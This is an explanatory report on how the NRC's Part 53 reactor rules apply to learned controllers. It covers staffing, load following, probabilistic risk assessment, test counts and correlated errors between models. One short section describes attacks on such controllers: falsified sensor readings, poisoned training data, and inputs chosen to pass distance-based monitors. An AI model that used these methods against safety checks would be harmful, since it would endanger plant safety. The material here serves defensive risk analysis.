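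Hybrid Power Technologies instead wanted the rule to require a manager physically present on every shift with authority over all operations. It argued that nuclear plants are exceptionally complex to manage, as the causes of early major accidents showed. The NRC considered the requirement too restrictive for a rule that has to fit many kinds of plant.

Part 53 sets no maximum number of reactors per operator. The applicant has to show that its staffing is sufficient for continual monitoring. Learned monitors could help by drawing operators' attention to the readings that matter, but they could also make the job impossible by producing too many false alarms. The detector in the earlier example produced about 180 false alarms an hour from a single signal. An operator responsible for ten reactors, with one such detector on each, would receive a false alarm about every two seconds.

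Remote operation also explains the present wording of the shutdown requirement. The proposed rule required an immediate shutdown capability only in the design of self-reliant plants. Seymour pointed out that operators of interaction-dependent plants could also be off site, and that the designer of a reactor that controlled its own power might leave out a way for those operators to shut it down. The NRC agreed and extended the requirement to both classes.

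An operator in another state can shut the reactor down only while the communications link works. The applicant would have to explain what happens when the link fails, and an automatic shutdown is the obvious answer. The link also gives an attacker another way to reach the plant, so the applicant would have to address it under the cybersecurity rules.

### Refusing an unsafe demand for power

Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the load-following provisions as new and exclusive to Part 53. The rule defines load following as automatically changing a plant's output to match expected demand in response to outside instructions or signals. If an operator changes the power by hand, the NRC treats it as a normal load change, and the load-following provisions do not apply.

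An outside signal may ask for something that the plant cannot safely do. Section 53.740(f), in eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026), therefore permits load following only if something or someone can immediately refuse such a demand. The applicant needs at least one of three means:

- an automatic protection system with more cautious settings than the reactor's usual protection
- an automated control system
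- a licensed operator.

Suppose a reactor can safely raise its power by 5 per cent a minute, and a grid signal would raise it by 20 per cent a minute. (All figures in this example are invented.) An automated control system could limit the increase to 5 per cent a minute. A protection system would respond more crudely. If the reactor's usual protection acts at 110 per cent of full power, a separate setting for load following might act at 103 per cent, perhaps by shutting the reactor down. A shutdown would be safe, but expensive if it happened often.

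The text does not exclude a learned control system from this role, or require a human or a conventional system to check its decisions. An applicant could therefore use the same model to decide whether a demand is safe and to follow it. This would be a poor design, because a model that overestimates how fast the reactor can change power might accept a dangerous demand and then carry it out. A few lines of conventional code that compare each demand with a fixed limit would be much easier to justify.

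Normally, a licensed person must monitor the plant whenever anyone operates apparatus that may affect its power, even if the apparatus is not a control. The section also lifts this requirement during load following, so software at a grid company could raise and lower a reactor's output without an operator approving each change. The separate requirement for continual monitoring at self-reliant plants still applies.

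This is probably the most useful clause in the staffing rules for controllers like the one tested on the simulated Holos-Quad. It covers the everyday task they were designed for, and it lets the applicant use a simpler system to reject unsafe demands.

### Can a learned component take over the operator's safety role?

The five tests prevent a self-reliant plant from relying on people, but they do not specify what must replace the operator. An applicant could argue that a neural network passes the tests because it is equipment and its actions are not human actions.

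The NRC's replies partly support this argument. Romney Duffey asked whether every event would require some human action unless the plant was fully automated. The NRC answered that a plant could rely on automated systems or on inherent characteristics such as heat transfer, and that the choice was up to the applicant. But, as described earlier, it refused to name digital controls as a way of passing the fourth test. The two answers are compatible if a digital system can pass on its own merits but is not presumed to be robust.

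The fourth test would still be difficult for a learned component. A technician might install the wrong version of the model or miscalibrate a sensor that it uses, and the applicant would need engineered protection against both errors. It is less clear whether the test covers mistakes in the training data. If someone mislabelled the recordings of one kind of accident, the model might do nothing when that accident occurred. An opponent could call this a human error that makes a safety feature unavailable. But that reading would also cover programmers' mistakes in conventional software, so the NRC may prefer to limit the test to errors in operation and maintenance. The applicant would then have to address the mislabelling under the design and quality requirements.

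The other half of the test concerns what happens after equipment fails. At a self-reliant plant, the applicant cannot count on a human standing ready to take over, though this is often proposed as a way to make AI safer. If the learned component fails in an accident, other equipment has to keep the plant safe without manual help. The ban on relying exclusively on one feature leads to much the same result.

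Suppose a learned controller decides when to open the gas-cooled reactor's backup valve, and a mechanical device opens the valve at a fixed temperature regardless of what the controller does. This design might pass, but if the mechanical device can satisfy the tests, the plant probably doesn't need the learned controller for safety. If the applicant replaced the mechanical device with a second learned controller, it would have to show that the two controllers do not fail together, which is much harder.

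In its replies, the NRC predicted that many developers would limit the human role through inherent characteristics and highly reliable passive features, and would therefore need little additional human factors review. The NRC does not require this approach, but a developer who relies on a neural network should expect a longer review. Green and colleagues note that the industry uses "inherent" and "passive" inconsistently, so even a developer who avoids learned components may have to justify calling a feature inherent or passive.

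They also warn that people often stay involved after a designer assigns a function to a machine. Someone may have to act as a backup or correct a wrongly configured system, and may take the wrong action. They think the usual methods for dividing work between people and machines may not suit self-reliant plants, and that the NRC needs better ways to assess how well a plant withstands human error.

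A developer can keep a human backup by accepting the interaction-dependent class. The staffing plan could still propose a smaller crew than the older rules require, but the operators would need individual licences. The NRC says that individually licensed operators, unlike generally licensed ones, may not use a simulator to maintain proficiency. If a learned controller did all the routine work, the operators would have few chances to practise on the reactor itself, even though the plant would depend on them in an accident.

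## Can testing show how often a learned component will fail?

If a learned controller takes over an operator's routine work or helps protect the reactor, the plant's risk analysis has to include its failures. If the applicant uses a PRA, that normally means estimating how often the controller fails. Testing can support modest reliability claims fairly easily. About 300 tests without a failure are enough to claim that a component fails no more than 1 time in 100, and about 3,000 are enough for 1 in 1,000. A claim of 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000 tests without a failure, and at that scale small differences between the tests and the real plant matter more than the number of tests.

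### What a PRA needs from a component

Analysts estimate a failure probability per demand for equipment that acts only when needed, such as a trip system, and a failure rate per hour or per year for equipment that runs all the time, such as a load-following controller.

One component may need several estimates. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2021) lists four ways a control action can be unsafe. The action may be missing when the plant needs it, or happen when the plant doesn't need it. It may come too early, too late or in the wrong order, or it may last for the wrong length of time. A learned controller could fail in all four ways, each with its own frequency.

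NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2022), a trial-use guide, describes what a good estimate involves. The analyst defines each quantity clearly, combines general industry records with data on the particular design and plant, accounts for the conditions in which the component will work, and describes the estimate's uncertainty.

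Analysts can estimate how often older equipment fails because they have records of its performance. One example is the bistable, a device that switches when a signal crosses a set value. NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, which Idaho National Laboratory prepared and the agency published in June 2026, lists 55 bistable failures in 102,094 demands and gives the average failure probability as 0.000544, or about 1 in 1,800. That figure matches the result of a common statistical rule, which adds half a failure to the failures and one demand to the demands before dividing.

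### Why software fits badly

Bistables wear out or break, and identical ones usually fail at different times. Software does not wear out, but it can contain faults from mistakes in the specification or the code. A fault does no harm until the plant produces an input that triggers it. Every copy of the program then fails whenever it receives that input in the same state.

The randomness in software failures comes mostly from the plant, which produces the triggering inputs at unpredictable times. A software failure probability therefore describes the program together with its operational profile, which is the set of conditions it meets in service and how often each occurs. The same program might fail once in a million demands at one plant and once in a hundred at another where the combination of readings that triggers the failure is more common.

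All of this also applies to a frozen model. An engineer who finds a fault in conventional code can often work out which other inputs will trigger it, but the inputs on which a neural network fails may have nothing obvious in common.

The NRC study found 43 reports of digital failures that US plants sent to the agency between 2016 and 2023, and 20 of them involved software. Errors in design and modelling caused 45 per cent of the software failures, wrong logic settings caused 25 per cent, wrong configurations or set points caused another 25 per cent, and inadequate procedures caused the rest. Plants discovered about 66 per cent of all the digital failures during normal operation and only 24 per cent through testing.

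These counts cannot give a failure probability, because nobody has matched them to the number of demands or hours of operation. According to the study, trends are hard to interpret without knowing how many digital systems the plants had installed. The study also covered 636 possible digital failures in an industry database. Of the 178 that involved software, 61 per cent had no known cause.

### How nuclear analysts have handled software

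Earlier NRC research, which the 2026 study reviews, found that fault trees suit hardware and depend on failure rates that do not apply to software. One project studied a digital controller for feedwater pumps using Markov models, which describe a system as moving between states such as working, degraded and failed. These models captured interactions that the usual methods missed but became hard to manage for larger systems. Another project used dynamic models, which follow events over time and can reveal faults that depend on the order of events. Both projects lacked data on how often software fails.

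Borrowing failure figures from other industries is risky even for hardware. For a digital processor whose failures may go unnoticed for 31 days, one NRC report gave a failure probability of 0.00086 based on nuclear experience and 0.019, about 22 times as high, based on offshore platforms. Hardware quality and working conditions explain some of the difference, and both are easier to compare than software quality.

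Zhang and colleagues describe a method for software with very little test data. They assume that software failures come from human errors during development, and estimate how often people make such errors and fail to catch them. They applied the method to a digital trip system with four parallel divisions. The software in a single processor had an estimated failure probability of 0.00016, or about 1 in 6,400. The estimate for the whole system was 0.0000013, and the main contributor was the mechanical failure of control rods to drop.

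The method gives an analyst an estimate early in a project, which Zhang and colleagues describe as rough. Confirming the estimate for the one processor by testing would take about 19,300 demands without a failure.

They also note a suggestion to use their wider risk process for the learned models in NAMAC, the system that advised operators on the simulated EBR-II. The process's estimates of human error would be less convincing there, because a developer can follow every procedure correctly and still produce a network that gives wrong answers if nobody had suitable data for some conditions.

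The 2026 study recommends that the NRC consider adding digital failures to its main equipment database. It also recommends better guidance on digital systems in probabilistic risk assessments. So even for conventional software, an applicant cannot look up an accepted failure probability.

### The arithmetic of failure-free tests

Suppose a component fails with probability *p* on each demand, and the demands are independent. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p* and passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants this chance to be small if the component is as bad as *p*, so that a bad component is unlikely to pass them all. If *a* is the largest acceptable chance, then (1 − *p*)ⁿ = *a*. Taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

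*n* = ln(*a*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For 95 per cent confidence, *a* is 0.05. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small *p*, the tester needs about 3/*p* tests, all without a failure.

The table compares these numbers with real experience. US reactors had about 340 unexpected trips from 2016 to 2023, or about 43 a year, according to the NRC study. The last column shows how long the whole US fleet would take to supply the tests if every trip placed a demand on the same component.

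| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free tests at 95% confidence | Years of unexpected US trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 70 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 7,000 |

A learned component would need only a few hundred tests to support figures like those in the loss-of-grid example (1 in 100 and 1 in 20), and a developer could run them on a simulator in a day. Testing is therefore manageable for applicants who need only modest reliability from a learned component and get the rest from other equipment.

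Raising the confidence level requires relatively few extra tests. To show a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, the tester needs 2,995 tests for 95 per cent confidence and 4,603 for 99 per cent. Showing a lower failure probability requires many more, since each tenfold reduction multiplies the number of tests by ten.

A test plan that allows one failure from the start needs more tests, about 4,740 to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the developer responds to a failure by retraining the model, the earlier successes belong to a different model and the count should start again. Otherwise, a developer could keep testing and retraining until a model passed 2,995 tests in a row partly by luck.

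To show that a continuously running component fails no more than once in a given period, on average, a tester needs to run it without failure for about three times that period. In an earlier example, a conventional controller wrongly raised the reactor's power to a dangerous level once in 50 years. Showing that a learned controller is at least that good would take 150 years of operation without such a mistake, or 15 years at ten identical reactors. Showing that it makes this mistake no more than once in five years would take 15 reactor-years.

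### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula works only if testers draw the tests at random from the true operational profile. For example, a test set in which the pump seldom slowed quickly would have made NAMAC look more reliable than it was. Testers can choose the wrong mix of tests for a protection system without realising it, because real demands are rare and the next serious one may not resemble the last.

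The tests must also be independent. A frozen neural network gives the same output for the same input, so repeating a test adds no evidence, and running a slight variation of it adds little. If 3,000 simulated accidents are really 300 different ones, each with ten tiny variations, they may be worth only about 300 tests, which would support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100, not 1 in 1,000.

A person or program also has to judge correctly whether the component failed each test. If the judge misses one failure in five at random, the tester needs 3,744 tests instead of 2,995. A judge that always misses one kind of failure is worse, because no number of tests will reveal those failures. This could happen if the simulator that supplied the training data also judges the component's answers.

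The model must also stay frozen, both during the tests and afterwards.

### How prior belief changes the answer

The 95 per cent in the formula means that a component with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing every test, not that the component has a 95 per cent chance of being better than 1 in 1,000. To reach the second kind of conclusion, the analyst has to start with a prior, a statement of what was believable before the tests, and update it with the results. This Bayesian approach suits a PRA because it produces a full range of possible failure probabilities.

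A common prior is the beta distribution. Its two parameters, *α* and *β*, act roughly like counts of failures and successes that the analyst has already seen. After *n* tests without a failure, *β* becomes *β* + *n*, and the average failure probability is *α* / (*α* + *β* + *n*).

Suppose three analysts see the same 2,995 failure-free tests. The first assumes beforehand that every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The second uses the half-failure rule that matches the bistable figure. The third makes the same assumption as the first but also counts 20,000 earlier simulator runs as genuine successes.

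| Starting point | Average failure probability after the tests | Chance that it is below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely (*α* = 1, *β* = 1) | 0.00033 | 26% |
| Half-failure rule (*α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.5) | 0.00017 | 56% |
| Credit for 20,000 simulator runs (*α* = 1, *β* = 20,001) | 0.000043 | 90% |

The figures in the middle column differ by almost a factor of eight, although all three analysts used the same test results. Before the new tests, the last analyst was already 86 per cent sure that the failure probability was below 1 in 10,000, and the tests raised that only to 90 per cent. A reviewer who sees only the final figure might think the tests had shown far more than they did. The reviewer should ask how sure the analyst was before the tests and why the simulator runs should count as much as the tests.

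### The limit for very rare failures

In 1993, Butler and Finelli and, separately, Littlewood and Strigini argued that testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that people wanted from some safety-critical software. Showing that software fails no more than once per billion hours on average takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

The Bayesian approach does not remove this limit. If all failure probabilities are considered equally likely before testing, the chance that a component passes another *n* tests after passing *n* is (*n* + 1) / (2*n* + 1), which is close to one half when *n* is large. A component that has passed 2,995 tests therefore has about an even chance of passing the next 2,995. Anyone much more confident than that must be relying on something besides the tests.

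Nuclear claims are often less extreme, and computers can now run tests cheaply. NAMAC's simulated accidents lasted 200 seconds each, so a hundred machines running in real time could finish 299,572 tests of that length in about a week. More detailed physics would take longer. The neutron calculations for Purdue's reactor originally took two hours per run, and at that rate the same machines would need about eight months.

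So the simulator's accuracy may have replaced the number of tests as the main obstacle. Suppose the simulator misrepresents 1 in every 1,000 real demands in some important way. The component might fail on all of those demands even if it never fails in simulation, so even a million simulated tests couldn't support a claimed failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. To support a lower rate, the developer has to show that the simulator is right about the rare demands, for which real measurements are scarcest.

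Another response is to base the prior only on what engineers can justify. They can rarely justify a complete beta distribution, but they may be able to justify a single statement about the component. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

Suppose reviewers are 90 per cent sure that a component's failure probability is no worse than 1 in 10,000, and they want to be 95 per cent sure that it is no worse than 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts 90 per cent of the belief exactly at 1 in 10,000 and the other 10 per cent just above 1 in 1,000, because a much worse component would probably fail during the tests. The reviewers then need 830 failure-free tests. If they are only 50 per cent sure at the start, they need 3,270.

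Confidence in the developer's methods can therefore replace more than 2,000 tests. For conventional software, reviewers might base that confidence on how similar products from the same team have performed. It is harder to justify for a neural network in a reactor, because few such networks have a comparable record. The method prevents reviewers from adding unstated assumptions, but they cannot use it to check whether 90 per cent confidence was reasonable.

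### Weighting the tests

Some reliability models for neural networks divide the possible inputs into regions and estimate a failure probability for each. The overall failure probability is the average of these estimates, weighted by how often the plant will operate in each region. Testers can then run many tests in rare but difficult regions without distorting the overall figure.

Suppose a learned trip element faces three kinds of accident, and the developer tests it 1,000 times on each. (These figures are invented.)

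| Accident | Share of real demands | Failures in 1,000 tests | Contribution to failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 9% | 2 | 0.00018 |
| Fast | 1% | 100 | 0.00100 |

The total is 0.00118, or about 1 in 850. A simple average over all 3,000 tests would give 1 in 29, which is far too high because the developer deliberately tested so many fast accidents.

The accuracy of the weighted figure depends on the weights. If fast accidents make up 3 per cent of demands instead of 1 per cent, with correspondingly fewer slow ones, the figure rises to 0.0032. An analyst has to estimate these shares from a PRA or plant records, and for a new reactor the estimates may be little more than informed guesses.

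The slow accidents contribute more uncertainty than the fast ones, even though the element never failed on them. At 95 per cent confidence, 1,000 failure-free tests still allow a failure probability as high as 0.003. Since slow accidents make up 90 per cent of demands, they could add 0.0027 to the total failure probability, more than twice the original estimate. Further tests on the slow accidents would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than further tests on the fast ones, where the failures occurred.

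The approach also assumes that the model behaves similarly throughout a region, so that a few test points can represent the rest. This assumption is easier to defend when the regions are small, but the number of regions grows quickly as they shrink. Dividing the range of each of ten inputs into ten parts gives ten billion regions. The analyst then has to group them, which brings back the risk that a large region that looks safe contains a small cluster of failures.

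### What studies of learned predictors have measured

Published results for learned predictors in reactors, such as the average error below 1 per cent for neutron flux at PUR-1, mostly describe accuracy. A PRA cannot use them directly, because an average error does not determine how often a large error occurs. A predictor that is always wrong by 1 per cent has the same average error as one that is exactly right 99 times in 100 and wrong by 100 per cent the other time. If the plant can tolerate errors up to 5 per cent, the first never fails and the second fails 1 time in 100.

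To get a figure for a PRA, the developer must first define failure in terms of what the plant needs. For a trip based on NAMAC's estimate, failure might mean underestimating the fuel temperature by more than the allowance in the trip setting. The developer would then draw test accidents at random from the operational profile, keep them out of the training data, and count the failures.

Lin and colleagues proposed that NAMAC's models meet criteria for accuracy and coverage before anyone uses them. Coverage compares the scenarios used in training with those the model will face in service. This comparison would help show where test results apply, but meeting the criteria would not produce a failure probability. Lin and colleagues described the project as still at the scoping stage.

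A developer would need a much larger data set than theirs. Even if their 1,024 training accidents had all been fresh, independent tests with no failures, they would have supported a claimed failure rate of only about 1 in 340, and only for one type of accident.

### When there is no operating experience

Tom Gurdziel doubted that a PRA was much use without operating experience, and he opposed applying Part 53 as a whole to new types of reactor for the same reason. He proposed that a small panel of experts handle each new type until somebody had built one and run it for five to seven years. The NRC agreed that the first application for a new design would be hard to prepare and review, but it did not accept that this was a problem with Part 53. It said that discussions before an application and inspections during construction and operation could largely address his concerns.

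This is a reasonable defence of the rule, because a new reactor has the same lack of experience under Part 50. It does not help an applicant who needs a failure probability before the plant starts. Gurdziel's waiting period would not help much either for a protection function. Each of the more than ninety US reactors has had an unexpected trip roughly once every two years, so seven years at one plant would give a learned trip element perhaps three or four real demands. With three successes and no other evidence, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure probability is still 63 per cent.

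Five to seven years would be much more useful for a load-following controller, because it runs every day. Its developer could learn how the plant really behaves and correct the operational profile and the simulator to match.

The NRC's trial guide on PRAs does not yet settle how to fill the gap. The agency wrote the 2022 version for reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant and are seeking licences under Parts 50 and 52. The first trial ended in May 2024. In a notice of 20 August, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), the NRC announced a revision with "minimal changes". It took comments until 19 October and plans a further three-year trial. The agency does not regard the staff positions as final and wants to resolve the remaining technical issues by using the guide on actual applications.

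With so few changes, an applicant with a learned component will probably have to work mainly from the guide's general requirements. Under the 2022 text, the PRA has to include common-cause failures, dependencies between systems and the effects of abnormal conditions, and the analyst has to identify where the model is uncertain. An applicant who bases a failure probability on 2,995 tests without a failure would therefore need to explain where those tests came from and how well they matched the plant.

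The guide also gives some idea of how the NRC may treat a lack of operating experience. The industry's PRA standard left out errors of commission (wrong actions by operators). NRC staff objected that these reactors had "little to no operating experience" to justify the omission, and asked analysts to look for such errors. By the same reasoning, an applicant should consider harmful actions by a learned controller as well as failures to act. Thousands of tests in which the controller shut the reactor down when necessary would not show how often it closes the wrong valve.

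## Which failures of learned components can a risk assessment miss?

A learned controller's mistake, such as closing the wrong valve, affects the calculated risk only if an analyst has included it in the event tree. Event trees suit equipment that either works or breaks, but a learned component can also cause harm when every part of it works as built. Analysts can usually add such a failure to the tree once someone has identified it, but they can't always assign it a credible probability.

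### Inputs unlike the training data

Training does little to constrain a network's outputs for inputs far from the training examples. Wang, Lin and Dinh (2023) studied this problem in the networks behind NAMAC in *Data coverage assessment on neural network based digital twins*. They note that a network's structure affects how it extrapolates, so two networks that fit the same data equally well may give different answers outside it.

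A plant can operate outside the range of a model's training data without having an accident. *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Measurement and Virtual Calibration in Boiling Water Reactors* (2024) presents a model that predicts the readings of neutron detectors inside the core. The paper warns that a new fuel design, or a different way of controlling the reaction, could change the data substantially and make the predictions much worse.

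Idaho National Laboratory tested a network that estimates fuel temperature in a simulated EBR-II reactor (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*). The study trained the network on 125 loss-of-flow accidents and counted an estimate as wrong if it missed by more than 10°C. About 16 per cent of estimates were wrong in new accidents similar to the training set, 21 per cent in hotter accidents and 24 per cent in colder ones. Each estimate covers a single moment, with 2,000 moments taken from each accident, so these percentages are not failure probabilities per accident.

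An analyst can represent this failure by adding a fork for whether the accident lies inside the training range, with a different failure probability on each branch. Locating the boundary of that range is the hard part. The laboratory's method, Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation (DARE), checks each estimate as the plant runs. It finds the closest training examples (three in this study), scores their closeness from 0 to 1, and rejects the estimate if the average score is below 0.5.

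DARE let through no wrong estimates in any of the three test sets. In the hotter accidents, however, it rejected 68 per cent of all estimates, although 79 per cent of them were correct. A filter like this replaces many wrong estimates with missing ones, so the event tree needs another branch point for whatever takes over when the filter rejects an estimate. The result also depends on how far from an example the developer allows an estimate to be. When the researchers tuned those distances for the best results on the training accidents, DARE let through about 500 wrong estimates in the similar accidents.

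### Wrong answers from healthy equipment

*Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) points out that most neural networks have no "don't know" output. Suppose a network sorts pump vibrations into "healthy" and "worn bearing". If a bolt works loose, the network still outputs one of those two labels. It may give "healthy" a high score while the processor passes its self-test and no alarm sounds.

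A fault tree can include a wrong answer from a learned component, but only as a separate event from a lost signal, which often shuts the plant down safely. An analyst who takes a failure rate from hardware records will omit wrong answers from the assessment.

Developers can estimate a model's uncertainty by training about ten networks from different random starting points and treating disagreement among them as a sign of unfamiliar data. Wang and colleagues found that measures of this kind could separate familiar from unfamiliar data in NAMAC's networks, given a suitable algorithm and threshold. But networks trained on the same data can all give the same wrong answer.

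The uncertainty estimate can fail outside the training range. *Uncertainty Aware ML-based surrogate models for particle accelerators* (2022) compared three methods on data from a Fermilab accelerator. On unfamiliar data, all three made worse predictions and understated their uncertainty, although one was about three times better calibrated than the others.

DARE catches some of these errors because it checks the model's answer as well as its inputs. For example, the training data include examples near a coolant flow of 350 kg a second and a sodium temperature of 520°C, but none of those examples has fuel at 690°C, so DARE would reject that estimate. This does not catch every error. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) applies a similar distance check to a model that forecasts reactor accidents, and cautions that a wrong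 forecast can stay close to the training data throughout. Averaging the distance over a whole forecast can also hide a brief departure from the training data.

### Actions that are harmful only in some plant states

NAMAC's advice to speed up the healthy pump was right for the accident in its test. If the pipe leaving that pump had a leak, the same action would push more coolant out through the leak. An event tree with a single fork for "controller works" would count the action as a success in both cases.

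The analyst can put the leak first and then give the controller a separate failure probability for each plant state. This works for a few conditions, but ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 states, and someone has to decide which of them matter.

Distance checks may not help much here. The accident-forecasting model includes signals that show which safety systems are running, but its distance check leaves them out because the statistics do not suit on-or-off values. The check could therefore miss an unusual combination of running equipment when the plant's temperatures are ordinary.

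### Errors that build up through feedback

A controller's actions change the plant, which in turn changes the controller's next inputs. The copied controllers described earlier, which decide when to add or dilute boron, learned from the actions of a conventional controller. If a copy dilutes slightly too much, the plant may reach a state that the original controller would never have produced, and the copy's next action may be worse.

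Suppose two controllers each take an action that leaves the power 0.1 per cent from where it should be. If each later action by the first controller multiplies the deviation by 1.1, the deviation is about 12 per cent after 50 actions. If each later action by the second multiplies it by 0.9, the deviation almost disappears. A test that checks single actions against recorded data would find the same 0.1 per cent error in both controllers.

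Event trees represent this poorly because the controller doesn't fail at any one moment. An analyst can still enter the outcome, such as "controller raises power too far", as an initiating event. Estimating how often it happens requires running the controller and the plant together, in simulation or in reality.

### Deliberately manipulated inputs

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Idaho National Laboratory built a testbed that imitates a reactor's digital instrumentation. In *Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems*, they used it to study threats to the learned models inside autonomous controls. An attacker might falsify sensor readings or corrupt the training data before the model reaches the plant.

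An event tree can show what follows when an attacker feeds false readings to a learned component, but the component's normal failure rate is almost no help in estimating how likely such an attack is. If a model gives a wrong answer on 1 in 10,000 ordinary inputs, an attacker who finds one of those inputs and can reproduce it will cause a failure every time. The attacker can also choose false readings well within the training range, which a check for distance from the training data would accept.

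### Why copies of one model don't protect against its errors

Suppose a trip system has four channels and shuts the reactor down when any two signal a trip. Each channel misses a necessary shutdown 1 time in 1,000. The system fails only if at least three channels fail, which happens about 4 times in a billion if they fail independently. If all four run the same frozen model on the same readings, they all miss the same shutdowns, and the system fails 1 time in 1,000. The extra channels still protect against a failed processor, but not against the model's errors.

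*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends training models with different architectures, data or starting points to make them diverse. Such models may still have a lot in common. In a 2024 report, Shorthill and colleagues list three ways software in different systems can be linked: shared inputs, functional requirements and designs. They recall that in 1990 four mathematics programs, from different companies and in different programming languages, produced the same incorrect results.

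They also give a formula for counting the groups of components that might fail together. Each category of *N* shared items contributes a factor of 2ᴺ − 1, so one shared input, two sets of requirements and two designs give 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 possible groups. Training data would be a sensible fourth category for learned components, and two data sets would raise the number to 27.

### How often separately trained models err together

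Engineers knew about this problem before machine learning. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed that programs written independently by different people do not necessarily fail independently. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reviews later studies of conventional software, which found that diversity often brought significant gains, but usually much smaller than independent failures would have given.

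*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found similar evidence in a comparison of hundreds of models, which often chose the same wrong answer. Two models with no publicly known connection agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Models agreed more often on wrong answers if they had the same developer or basic architecture, or if they were more accurate. If the result for accuracy holds for reactor components, improving each channel would reduce errors, but the channels would have a larger proportion of the remaining errors in common.

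*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions. The correlations were between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 means the errors rose and fell together perfectly. These correlations probably overstate the models' shared flaws. If two forecasters both give a surprising event a 10 per cent chance and it happens, they make the same large error even if both judged the evidence well.

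*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's test on 48 programs written by AI agents. Most of the programs never failed, but the others did not fail independently. Using different agents, models or programming languages did not reliably produce different failures. These programs are conventional code, so the result is better evidence about relying on AI programmers for diversity than about trained controllers.

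Neural networks for self-driving cars are a closer comparison to reactor instruments. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found in preliminary experiments that developers cannot assume the networks' errors are independent, even when the networks use different sources of data. The experiments did not test physically different sensors, such as a camera and a radar, whose errors might be more independent.

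None of these studies measured joint errors in reactor controllers, so an applicant would have to measure them. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) offers a useful measure, which divides the actual improvement from voting by the improvement expected if failures were independent. Suppose three models are each wrong 10 per cent of the time. If they erred independently, a majority vote would be wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If tests show the vote is wrong 8 per cent of the time, voting has delivered 2 of the expected 7.2 percentage points of improvement, or about 28 per cent.

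### Looking for harmful actions

Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for failures that can happen without anything breaking. They first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous plant states that could cause them. They then draw the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. For every command, they consider the four kinds of unsafe action described earlier. Finally, they look for what could cause those unsafe actions.

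STPA is a good way to find actions that are harmful only in some plant states. For NAMAC, an analyst might write "speeds up the pump while its outlet pipe is leaking", which suggests a test. But STPA doesn't show whether the network would take that action. It normally traces causes to a controller's model of the plant or its rules for choosing actions, and an analyst may not be able to inspect either in a single neural network.

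Idaho National Laboratory and the University of Pittsburgh combined STPA with fault trees in a method called RESHA. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control*, set out its seven steps:

1. Draw the system, including its redundant parts.
2. Build a fault tree of the hardware failures.
3. Use STPA to list unsafe control actions at each level of redundancy.
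4. Add the relevant ones to the fault tree as software failures.
5. Add common-cause failures wherever components share software.
6. Find the smallest combinations of failures that disable the system.
7. Look for the triggers of those failures and change the design.

A RESHA analysis of a digital trip system with four divisions found 196 potential unsafe control actions. No combination of three or fewer failures disabled the whole system, but 468 combinations of four did. When the separate backup protection system and the manual controls were removed from the analysis, 13 single events could each disable what remained. All 13 were common-cause failures, eight of them in software.

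One scenario starts with a faulty pressure signal from a steam generator. Every processor runs the same software, so they all initiate shutdown too late. Learned channels that share a sensor could fail the same way, even if each used a different model.

### Numbers for a digital trip system

PRADIC, a larger framework from the same laboratory, adds probabilities and consequences to RESHA. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the method described earlier to estimate software failure probabilities from developers' likely errors, then divides each probability between independent and common-cause failures.

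For the processors that compare plant readings with trip limits, Bao and colleagues assigned 42.9 per cent of software failures to a cause shared by all eight processors, 56.8 per cent to a cause shared by the two in one division, and only 0.3 per cent to independent causes. These figures are structured judgments rather than measurements. They come from a scoring sheet that covers matters such as separation, testing and safety culture, which was designed for hardware and which they reweighted to suit software.

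They put the results into a risk model of a generic pressurised-water reactor.

| Quantity | Original model, analog systems | New model, digital systems |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the trip system fails on demand | 0.0000043 | 0.0000013 |
| Probability that the system for starting emergency equipment fails on demand | 0.00064 | 0.000021 |
| Core damage frequency from general plant upsets, per year | 0.0000011 | 0.00000058 |

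Some of the improvement may come from the change in modelling. The original model represented the emergency system's failure as one conservative common-cause event, while the new one used a detailed fault tree.

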